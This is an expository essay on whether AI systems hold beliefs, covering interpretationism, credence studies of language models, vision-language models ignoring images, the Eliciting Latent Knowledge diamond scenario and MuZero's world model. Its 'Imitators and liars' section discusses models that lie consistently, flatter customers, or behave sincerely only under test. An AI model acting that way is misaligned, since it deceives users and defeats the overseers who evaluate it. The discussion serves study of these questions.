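Researchers use probes to look for beliefs inside a system, but people inferred what others believe from their behaviour long before anyone could look inside a head. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) applied the same approach to raccoons. He thought it would make no difference if we called a raccoon's state a "registration", or a data structure in an "environmental information store", rather than a belief, because we would still use the ordinary logic of belief to predict the raccoon's behaviour. For example, if it has registered food in the bin and wants food, we would expect it to go to the bin.

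*True Believers*, an earlier essay by Dennett (1981), gives the general theory. The strategy is to predict what a system will do by assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is a believer, and that it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. This view is called interpretationism.

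Inferring belief from behaviour alone may seem too generous, since one could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replied that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so the interpretation adds no predictive power. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and its states are about heat only because someone connected it to a boiler. As engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, fewer interpretations would fit, until its states could hardly be about anything but the temperature of that room.

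According to interpretationism, two systems that would behave alike in every situation have the same beliefs, whatever their histories and whether or not they have a built-in aim at truth. Interpretationism therefore avoids the awkward results of the historical view, on which the swampman has no beliefs and two identical models can differ in theirs.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel adds an argument based on what the word "belief" is for. Suppose that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and that Jordan has a different internal architecture but would say, do and feel the same things. We could reserve "belief" for Trina, but we would then need another word for what the two share, and that word would be the useful one. Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist, which means he thinks that to believe something is to be disposed to act,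 think and feel in certain ways.

Schwitzgebel counts feelings as part of belief, so he doubts that a system without consciousness could fully believe anything. For such systems he proposes "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so, relies on it in other answers, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions, and keeps to it until it meets contrary evidence. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then listed the elements and changed its answer to cobalt. Schwitzgebel judged that models of that time had beliefs* about common knowledge at most.

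Saying consistent things may not be enough for a model to have beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein note that interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together to explain action, so a model also needs stable dispositions to act. They find some evidence of these in games and more in coding agents, which make plans, run tests and change course when a test fails. But they don't think the evidence settles the question, because users set the agents' goals, each session starts afresh, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. The first two objections seem weak, because employees also take their goals from others, and a person with amnesia still has beliefs during a conversation. The third is more serious, because a system whose behaviour changes with every rewording has no stable pattern to interpret.

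### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how stable the pattern is in nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave the models 500 cases of each of three tasks:

- judging from a patient's details whether the patient had chronic kidney disease;
- judging from the transcript of a game of Werewolf whether a particular player was secretly a werewolf;
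- judging which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

They asked 16 separate questions about each case. Three asked how likely the thing was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions came in three forms that should be equivalent. For example, a model should say yes to each of these if it thinks the chance of disease is above 20%:

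- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.
- Screen or don't screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 answers about a case, and they interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. In a simplified version of their formula,

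odds of saying yes = (odds of z ÷ odds of the threshold)^β

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and β measures how strictly the model acts on its belief. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and β is 5. A model with a z of 0.3 then says yes 94% of the time, and one with a z of 0.1 only 2% of the time. If β is 0.5, the figures are 57% and 40%, so knowing the belief hardly helps to predict the decision.

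Smolin and Wilder estimated quantities such as β from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. When they predicted the most capable models' decisions from the likelihood answers, or the reverse, they ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They remained accurate for forms of decision and whole tasks that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the formula. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

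Weaker models were much less predictable. They often needed a higher probability to say yes when the prompt presented the decision as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. In the best models, the one probability the model wrote down gave over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. This partly supports treating a model's written confidence as a measure of what it believes, although Smolin and Wilder did not compare written confidence with the probabilities the model gives to possible answers.

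Every prompt told the model to reason in writing before it answered. A capable model could therefore have estimated a probability afresh each time and compared it with the threshold, so the results may show only that its estimates agree with each other. To examine this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. These models seem to form part of their belief as they reason, which makes it unclear whether the believer is the trained model or the model in a particular conversation. Wilder raises the same question about a model that plays several characters.

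### Credence from a yes or a no

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to calculate a model's credence, its degree of belief, from one question. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities the model gives to every way of saying yes, such as "yes" and "indeed". They do the same for every way of saying no. Then

credence in p = assent ÷ (assent + dissent).

Suppose a model, asked whether a claim is true, assigns a total probability of 0.56 to the ways of saying yes and 0.14 to the ways of saying no. Its credence in the claim is then 0.56/(0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8. The remaining 0.30 goes to other replies, such as a refusal to discuss the subject. Hofweber and colleagues exclude these because a refusal may have nothing to do with what the model believes.

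But some of the other replies might be "I don't know", which has a lot to do with belief. A model that gave 0.04 to yes, 0.01 to no and 0.95 to "I don't know" would also have a credence of 0.8. Hofweber and colleagues also leave out "I am quite sure that p", so they can check separately whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence. The formula doesn't guarantee coherent credences, either. A model with a credence of 0.8 in p should have a credence of 0.2 in its negation, but it might say yes to both questions. The formula also assumes that the model's answers are sincere, so it gives a lying model a high credence in its lies.

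### Consistency and changes of mind

Early language models often gave inconsistent answers. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) tested models with about 100 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. When a model correctly accepted a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate", it was right about a consequence, such as "A viper has a brain", 85.6% of the time. A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models followed this rule, the contrapositive, only 16.5% of the time.

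A model could produce both figures by judging each sentence separately. If it accepted about 85% of statements like the first, it would still accept about 85% of them when it rejected the consequence. The models also gave the same answer to a reworded question only 69.5% of the time on one set of questions and 25.8% on another. When Hase's team changed one answer by further training, apparently unrelated answers changed too.

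Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that larger models have become far more consistent, but they tested decisions about one uncertain fact at a time, not logical relations between facts.

Testing how a model revises its beliefs is harder, because the right revision depends on what else it believes. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. One could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. They therefore used an artificial world for the 2024 experiment described earlier, in which an edited model fell short of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

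The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs when it meets strong contrary evidence. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, which seems to rule out such revision. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's internal activity still changes in response to what it reads, so it could revise some beliefs during a conversation even if the information stored in its parameters never changes.

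### Imitators and liars

A good imitator might pass all these tests. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, a model that only predicted what a competent doctor would write could give answers as coherent as the doctor's. Interpretationists accept that a perfect imitator is a believer. Schwitzgebel says that on this view even a piece of balsa wood would have beliefs if it always behaved like a believer, though presumably no piece of wood could. An imperfect imitator should fail somewhere. The models trained to speak as historical figures failed when they gave up the figures' false beliefs under questioning.

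A test that the imitator hasn't prepared for is hard to find. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on a puzzle named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Most models identified the sentence as odd, even when the researchers reworded it. They accepted it much more readily when a character was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, which doesn't commit the character to believing what it says.

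Zheng and colleagues then asked the models which sentences Robin could say in various situations and, separately, which situations Robin might be in after saying each sentence. The two sets of answers often conflicted. The models' written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about the paradox, and some models mentioned Moore nearly every time. This shows that a model can pass a famous test because it has read about the test. It doesn't show that the models lack beliefs, since people also learn such rules in philosophy classes.

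Smolin and Wilder's method cannot detect a model that lies consistently. They set the scale of z by assuming that the model's written probability equals z on average. Suppose a model had evidence that a patient's chance of disease was 10%, but wrote 90% and made every decision to match. The method would attribute to it a belief of about 90%. If the model lied only in the written probability, its decisions would not match that number, and the method would detect incoherence but not show which answers were lies.

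An interpreter can detect many liars by observing more varied behaviour. For example, the shop assistant model described earlier made sales claims and answered multiple-choice questions. The interpretation that best predicts both is that it had the right information and told customers what pleased them. Even a system that answered every yes-or-no question falsely would have to track the truth to be wrong every time. An interpreter would have to decide whether it was lying or using "yes" to mean "no", but would credit it with true beliefs either way.

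The hardest case is a system that behaves sincerely in every test but deceives people outside them. Interpretationists attribute beliefs on the basis of everything a system would do, which no set of tests can cover. They can therefore use evidence from inside a model, such as signs that it suspects it is being tested, to help predict what it would do in situations nobody has tried.

### Whether charity brings truth back

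Dennett's strategy depends on charity, the assumption that others are mostly right. Davidson made the same assumption. Dennett's rule is to begin by assuming that the system believes every truth that matters to it and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which mostly consists of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on a barstool correctly believes that he is in a bar, that he is near a barstool, and that he seems to see a snake.

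In Hase's 2021 study, models answered reworded versions of one set of questions consistently 91.8% of the time when their original answer was correct, but only 61.4% when it was wrong. Many of their mistakes were therefore too unstable to count as false beliefs.

The principle of charity still gives truth a role, but a weaker one than the truth criterion does. It requires most of a believer's beliefs to be true, but does not make any single belief defective for being false. Dennett judges each belief by what the system ought to believe given its experience. By that standard, a model whose training text always named Sydney as the capital of Australia ought to believe that Sydney is the capital.

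Wilder thinks some standard of rationality is unavoidable, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires could explain any behaviour. But the standard he and Smolin use requires only coherence. They did not use the true answers to estimate z, so a model that consistently mistook healthy patients for sick ones could do well on their main test.

Interpretationists can still explain why false beliefs usually cause trouble and false imaginings don't. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who held that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Acting on a false belief therefore tends to frustrate those desires. But John, whose false belief that he was healthy spared him distress, got what he wanted. An interpretationist could criticise his reasoning because he ignored his family history, but that criticism would apply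 even if he had turned out to be healthy. Anyone who thinks John's belief is also defective simply because it is false needs the truth criterion, but others can reject the first premise of the argument against belief in pretrained models and attribute beliefs to any model that behaves coherently enough.

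## A model that sees through a camera

Someone who keeps the truth criterion can still look for machines that meet it, and models with cameras are natural candidates. A language model learns about the world from what people write, whereas a camera's images depend on what is in front of the lens. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a model with a camera could have beliefs even without being trained to give truthful answers.

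### From pixels to words

A vision-language model is a multimodal model that takes in images and text and usually answers in text. A common design has three parts.

1. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each square into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An image 384 pixels wide and high, cut into squares of 16 pixels, gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors.
2. A projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses for tokens. In a small model called LLaVA-OneVision-S, it turns 1,152 numbers into 896.
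3. The language model receives the converted vectors together with the question and predicts an answer one token at a time.

The encoder often learns by matching pictures with captions, as in OpenAI's CLIP. Within a batch of images and captions, training makes each image's vector more similar to the vector of its own caption than to those of the other captions. Suppose an image's similarity is 4 to the right caption and 2 and 1 to two wrong ones. The probability of the right caption is then e⁴/(e⁴ + e² + e¹), or about 0.84, and the loss is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. Training therefore rewards any information that helps to tell the captions apart, and an encoder can distinguish "a dog on a beach" from "a cat on a sofa" without counting the animal's legs.

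Developers then train the projector, and often the language model too, to predict captions and answers to questions about images, using the same loss as in pretraining. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check. Before that stage, training rewards the model for matching text that people attached to pictures, so if most people captioned their photos of sea lions "seal", training would favour "seal".

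### Whether sight brings a standard with it

Hofweber and colleagues assume that perception is generally accurate, or at least has the function of being accurate. People's beliefs respond to what they see and hear. If a model's internal states respond to a camera in the same way, they become sensitive to the truth and in effect take on perception's standard of accuracy. Hofweber and colleagues think the states could then be beliefs.

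The argument depends on what counts as responding in the right way. Following the camera closely is not enough, because a state can track the truth without aiming at it. For example, a phone filter can add a dog's ears to someone's head during a video call. The ears follow every movement of the head, but they aren't a mistake just because the person has no such ears. The program's estimate of where the head is responds to the same camera, but it is supposed to be true, and if it is wrong, the ears will float beside the head.

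A camera has the function of recording light faithfully because its makers designed it to do that. Evolution could have given perception and belief their functions together, because an animal that saw accurately but ignored what it saw would not survive long. A developer who connects a camera to an already trained language model has provided only the function of perception. The language model's states acquire the function of being accurate about the scene only if training keeps them because they are accurate.

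Shanahan, who denies that a bare language model has beliefs, thinks talk of belief becomes more apt as a model gains senses, tools and a body. He holds that believing something requires the ability to update that belief on evidence from the world. A camera can supply such evidence. The language model on Mars in Cojocariu's example could learn where it was only by being told, but a model with a camera could have looked out of the window.

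### The sensorigraph

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a model's states come to be about the world through having senses. They imagine a future brain implant, the sensorigraph, that perfectly records everything its wearer senses and every movement they make. Millions of people wear one from birth, so the recordings cover everything they ever see, hear, say and write.

Engineers then train a network, the S-model, on these recordings. One part compresses each clip, perhaps five seconds long, into a vector, and another turns vectors back into clips. The S-model receives the start of a recording, predicts the next clip, and learns from its errors. After training, it can continue a recording indefinitely by using each clip it produces to predict the next. Nobody could distinguish the result from a recording of a real person's life.

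The S-model would connect the word "football" with the look of a pitch, the sound of a kick and the movement of a leg, but it would never have kicked anything. It would predict recordings of people's dealings with the world, just as a language model predicts text. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that connecting words with sensations is different from referring to the world, because connecting one set of vectors with another does not explain how either set comes to be about anything. They accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does.

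They think a model does not need senses to refer to the world, because a text-only model rewarded for accuracy can do so. They also think senses are not enough. CLIP learned only to pair pictures with captions, and they see no way for that to have given its states the function of carrying information about the world. They also discuss SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to break requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so putting it in a robot did not change the function of its states.

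They accept that senses and actions can help when training uses them. In an experiment by Hill and colleagues, an agent explored a virtual world and was told what unfamiliar objects were called, in sentences such as "This is a dax". It then earned rewards for following instructions such as "pick up a dax", so it had to be right about which object was the dax.

Their verdict on CLIP seems too harsh. Captions usually depend on what is in the picture, so training may have kept some of CLIP's states because they carried information about dogs or beaches. The taxi network trained on random routes seems to have acquired its location signal in much the same way.

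Hofweber's group would agree that a model does not need sight to aim at truth, since they think ratings for truthfulness could be enough. The claim that senses are not enough applies even more clearly to aiming at truth than to reference, because someone who imagines Paris refers to it without aiming at truth.

However, the S-model may come closer to aiming at truth than its objective suggests. A straight stick in water looks bent, and the S-model could predict that sight equally well by representing the stick as bent or as straight. But if the wearer runs a finger along the stick, the S-model also has to predict that it will feel straight. Representing a straight stick seen through water predicts both sensations. The more senses and movements the recordings include, the fewer false representations can predict them all. Training could then keep some states because they are accurate, much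 as having many different goals favoured accurate perception in the simulated animals.

### When the picture contradicts memory

Camera images can correct a model only if it relies on them when they conflict with what it has already learned. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this with altered images of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. For one task, they used an image generator to add a leg to 91 birds and mammals, then asked five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how many legs each animal had. The models answered correctly about 2% of the time and gave the normal number of legs about 94% of the time.

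Newer tests show a similar but smaller effect. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on altered images. The three studies used different images, so their figures are comparable only within each study.

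| Study | Who answered | Correct on normal images | Correct on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, animals | Five models | 100% | 2.1% |
| | People, after two seconds | 100% | 93.8% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |

These results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, and Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' written reasoning in most of their tests. At least one recent model seems to do much better. In October, a leaderboard from AnotherWrapper (2026) listed Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6% on what appears to be the test from Vo's group. GPT-5 had averaged 30.7% across all seven tasks in that group's test. Part of the improvement may come from better visual perception. ByteDance's *Seed2.1* reports that the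 model scored 73.7 on BabyVision, a test of perception, compared with 55.9 for GPT-5.5 and 22.2 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Optical illusions show the same reliance on memory. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Vo and colleagues found that o3 answered 92% of questions about well-known illusions correctly, but only 9% when they altered the pictures to reverse the right answer. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) also found that many models gave the same answer after the picture changed. In a more extreme case, which *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) attributes to Asadi and colleagues, models described images that were not there. In people, by contrast, knowledge tends not to change what they see. They still see the two Ebbinghaus circles as unequal after measuring them, although they believe the measurement.

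A model that gives the wrong answer often has the right information inside it. Vo and colleagues trained probes to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals from LLaVA-OneVision-S's internal activity. A probe on the image encoder was right 95.3% of the time, and a probe on the last layer of the language model was right 89.1% of the time. The model itself scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "four". In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Fu, Bonnen and colleagues similarly found that models did much worse than simple readouts of their own image encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images.

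Vo's group concludes that the language model overrides what the encoder detects with memorised knowledge, but that cannot be the whole explanation. When the images showed four or five plain rectangles, there was no usual number to memorise, and a probe on the last layer was right every time. The model still scored only 65.5%, so it can leave information unused even when memorised knowledge does not contradict it.

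Relying on memory can also be reasonable for a system that aims at truth. If a probe that is right 95% of the time indicates that a dog in a photo has five legs, but only one dog photo in a thousand shows five legs, the chance that this one does is only about 2%, so answering "four" would be sensible. People also make more mistakes when they get only a glimpse. Their accuracy fell to 50% when Vo's group showed them the altered animals for 0.2 seconds.

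This defence is weaker once a model has reason to expect unusual images. If half the photos showed five legs, the same probe result would make five legs about 95% likely. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were altered and to count only what was visible. Average accuracy rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%.

Vo and colleagues gave two models a stronger warning by showing them labelled examples of a normal and an altered animal, then hinting that the next animal also had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, so evidence could often correct its answers. The accuracy of o4-mini rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, and its responses sometimes included doubts about the labels. The model mostly stopped giving the normal number but still miscounted, which suggests that reliance on memory was not its only problem.

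A likely cause of these failures is that careful looking rarely improved the models' scores in training. Nearly every dog in a photograph has four legs, so a model that recognises a dog and recalls the number does almost as well as one that counts. The networks trained on shortest taxi routes could perform adequately with a poor map for a similar reason. This shortcut helps less when models are trained to point at objects, because they have to locate each leg. Moondream-2B, a very small model of this kind, gave the right number for 74% of the altered animals. Molmo-72B was right 90% of the time when it pointed before answering. Adding a camera is therefore more likely to make truth the standard for a model's states if training also rewards careful looking.

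### The diamond and the picture of the diamond

Even a model that analyzes its camera's images carefully can be wrong if someone tampers with the camera. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, learns to predict what the camera will show after a given series of actions. In one scenario, a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera. The screen shows the diamond still in place.

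Suppose also that researchers find a signal inside the predictor that is on whenever the diamond is in the vault and the camera is working. The signal might represent either the diamond or the picture of it.

| Situation | Signal for the diamond | Signal for the picture |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault | On | On |
| A thief has taken the diamond | Off | Off |
| A thief has taken the diamond and put up a screen | Off | On |

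If training included only the first two situations, either signal would have worked equally well. The frog's signal for food is ambiguous in the same way.

Including the third situation in training would help only if the missing diamond affected a later image. Suppose a guard eventually takes down the screen. A predictor that represented the theft would predict an empty vault, while one that represented only the picture would predict the diamond. If the second predictor gave the empty vault a probability of 0.01, its loss would be −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. But if this happened in only one recording in a thousand, the error would add less than 0.005 to the average loss per recording, so training would provide little incentive to correct it. If nobody ever discovered the theft, a false representation of the diamond would not increase the predictor's loss at all.

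Christiano, Cotra and Xu are most interested in a predictor that does represent the theft, and they ask how people could get that information out of it. They propose training a reporter, which would read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is in the vault. People would watch the video and supply the answers used in training. However, two different reporters could score equally well. One would translate what the predictor represents about the diamond, and the other would work out what a person watching the video would think. The two would disagree when the screen was up, but in those cases the people supplying the answers would be wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to favour the first reporter and found a possible counterexample to each.

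Hofweber and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own proposal: a camera might connect a model only with what the camera presents. Philosophers have long raised a similar doubt about human perception.

A security guard watching the video would also be fooled, but the guard's belief would still be about the diamond. After learning about the screen, the guard would stop believing that the diamond was in the vault, even though the picture had not changed. The guard would have no reason to give up a belief that the video showed a diamond.

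Researchers could test the predictor in a similar way by putting a scale under the diamond and training the predictor on the scale's readings as well. If the reading then dropped to zero while the picture stayed the same, a signal for the diamond should weaken, but a signal for the picture should not.

The predictor still differs from an animal, which goes hungry if it mistakes a picture of food for food. Training scores the predictor on the images, so a mistake about the diamond lowers its score only if the predictor also gets the image wrong. Adding other sensors would help, because a thief would have to fool them all. Developers could also have people open the vault to check the system's answers, and reward the correct ones, so that the rewards depended on whether the diamond was there.

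## A planning agent whose world model need only predict reward and value

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, from the results of its actions and not only from how well it matches text or images. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position in a game, and chooses an action according to its policy. The action leads to a new state and a reward, which is a number such as the points just scored. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows the policy. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 after one step and 8.1 after two.

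Some agents learn a policy from experience and never plan. Others also learn a world model, which predicts the results of each action, and use it to compare plans before acting. MuZero, a program from DeepMind, plans very well even though its world model was not trained to reproduce what the agent observes.

### Planning without a picture of the board

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) tested MuZero, whose network has three parts, on three board games and 57 Atari games without giving it the rules.

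1. The representation function turns what the agent has observed, such as a Go board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates its value and which actions look promising.

To choose a move, MuZero applies the second and third parts repeatedly to build a tree of possible futures. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and tends to play the move it explored most.

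Training takes a stretch of recorded play, gives the model the actions that the agent really took, and checks its predictions over the next five steps. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss at each step is

loss = error in reward + error in value + error in policy.

The model's reward prediction is trained to match the reward the agent received, and its policy prediction to match the search's choice of moves. The target for value is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's own estimate of what comes after. No part of the loss compares a predicted board or picture with a real one. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *MuZero*, say explicitly that hidden states need not match the true state of the environment. Their reason, in everyday terms, is that it is more useful to know that an umbrella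 will keep you dry than to model the pattern of raindrops.

MuZero set a record on Atari and matched its predecessor AlphaZero at board games, where AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of each game. In Go, it matched AlphaZero even when both had 10 seconds to search for a move, although MuZero had trained on searches of about a tenth of a second.

### The same value from a different world

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model has to get right if an agent will use it only to calculate values. A standard step in such calculations is the Bellman operator, T. For a policy π, and a function v that assigns a number to every state,

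T_π v(s) = expected value of [r + γ v(s′)],

where r is the reward for the next step, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is the discount for one step of delay. Someone who calculates this with a model instead of the real environment gets T̃_π v. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

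Suppose an agent in a game earns 1 point for each coin it collects. A ferry takes it, with equal chance, to an island with 10 coins or to an island with none. The agent's model predicts that the ferry always lands on an island with 5 coins. If the agent's policy is to collect every coin it finds, and delay doesn't matter, the ferry is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points on average. The model also predicts 5 points, so it is value equivalent for this policy, although the game contains no island with 5 coins.

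MuZero's original model could hardly have done better, because it was deterministic, predicting a single outcome for each action. If values of 0 and 10 are equally likely and the loss is the squared error, predicting 5 gives an average loss of 25, while predicting 0 or 10 gives 50. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* notes that being deterministic limits MuZero's performance where outcomes are random. But a single outcome can be enough for predicting value one step ahead. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) proves that, under certain continuity conditions, some deterministic model always gives the right expected value. Roughly, if value changes smoothly across a connected range of states, one of those states must have the average value, and the model can predict that state.

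The false model causes trouble when the policy or the reward changes. Suppose the agent can leave an empty island and sail to a port that always has 4 coins. It would then average 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points. But in the model, the agent always finds 5 coins on the island, so it has no reason to leave. The model would also predict the wrong reward if the game stopped counting coins and instead gave 1 point for having at least 8.

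| What the agent does and what earns points | True value of the ferry | Value according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Collects what it finds, 1 point per coin | 5 | 5 |
| Sails on if the island is empty, 1 point per coin | 7 | 5 |
| Collects what it finds, 1 point for at least 8 coins | 0.5 | 0 |

If an agent planning with this model could also earn 6 points by staying at home, it would stay, even though taking the ferry and sailing on when necessary is worth 7.

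Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies or functions to the requirement can only reduce the number of acceptable models. If the requirement covers all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment meets it. An agent doesn't need a perfect model, so *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) defines a looser condition, under which each state must have the same value in the model as in the environment for every policy in Π. Many models can meet this condition even when Π contains every policy, and planning perfectly with any of them gives the best policy for the real environment. These models can be wrong about anything that never affects reward, such as the scenery behind a racing car.

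The guarantee can fail if even one policy is missing from the set, because that policy might be the best one. In the ferry example, the missing policy is to sail on from an empty island. Grimm and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, lowering MuZero's loss lowers an upper bound on how far its model departs from the looser condition. This result does not establish how close a trained MuZero comes to meeting that condition, or for which policies.

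### What MuZero's model gets wrong

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three games: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward that each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the total that the game actually gave.

The predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead for actions an agent would normally take, but the errors grew as the series of actions got longer. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data. When the researchers ranked every possible series of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to choose it, the errors were larger for the less likely series. In the first two games, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate values for the policies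 that the same agents followed later. An agent can't find a better policy by planning if its model gives that policy the wrong value.

MuZero's search normally gets help from the learned policy. When it decides which action to explore next, it gives each action a score of

Q + c × P × √N/(1 + n),

where Q is the action's estimated value so far, P is the probability that the learned policy gives it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a weight. If the search has tried neither of two actions, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the second term is 90 times larger for the first action.

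He and colleagues removed this preference, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also stopped it from using the network's value estimates, so that it relied on the rewards the model predicted. Planning then failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout. It partly worked with the pole, but much less well than planning with a perfect model. With the learned policy restored, planning improved on the policy alone with the pole and in the spacecraft game, but not in Breakout. The learned policy saves time by pointing to good actions, and it steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is most accurate.

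This is consistent with MuZero's success in Go, where the search had the learned policy and value estimates, but it makes that success weaker evidence that the model is accurate. He and colleagues suggest that the model may mainly help the network estimate values and choose moves, and may be of limited use for discovering new plans.

### A model trained to show what the agent sees

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained the world model of another agent, Dreamer, to reconstruct the images the agent receives as well as predict rewards. Dreamer then improves its policy by practising on sequences that the model generates. In the ferry example, this model would have to allow for both a full island and an empty one, because the agent never saw an image of 5 coins.

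Dreamer outperformed MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a training curriculum. To test how each task affected the model's representations, Hafner and colleagues prevented either reconstruction or the prediction of reward and value from shaping them. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

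A drawback of reconstruction is that the model must also keep track of scenery. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) replaced reconstruction with a task in which one part of the network condenses each image into a list of numbers, and the model predicts the next list instead of the next image. They tested this on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft whose score mostly rewards achieving new things.

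| What shaped the model's representations | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing images (Dreamer) | 14.5% |
| Predicting the condensed images (Dreamer-CDP) | 16.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP, with reward prediction no longer shaping them | 12.7% |
| Predicting actions and value (MuDreamer) | 7.3% |
| Dreamer without reconstruction | 3.2% |

The first two scores differ by no more than the variation between runs, and Dreamer earned somewhat more total reward. So in this game, learning to predict what comes next mattered more than learning to predict reward. This is probably because rewards in Crafter are rare and so provide little to learn from.

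These agents are trained to earn reward, but they do best when part of their training selects for something else. A state in Dreamer's model that represents a tree may have survived training because it helped to reconstruct images of trees, whether or not trees brought any reward. There is therefore more reason to think that this state has the function of carrying information about trees than to think so of MuZero's hidden states. The doubt about the diamond in the vault still applies, because training compares the model's reconstructions with images, not with the things they show.

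Accuracy becomes more important when an agent cannot practise in the real environment. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap describe one such agent, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It learned to get diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, practising entirely inside a world model designed to predict accurately how objects interact.

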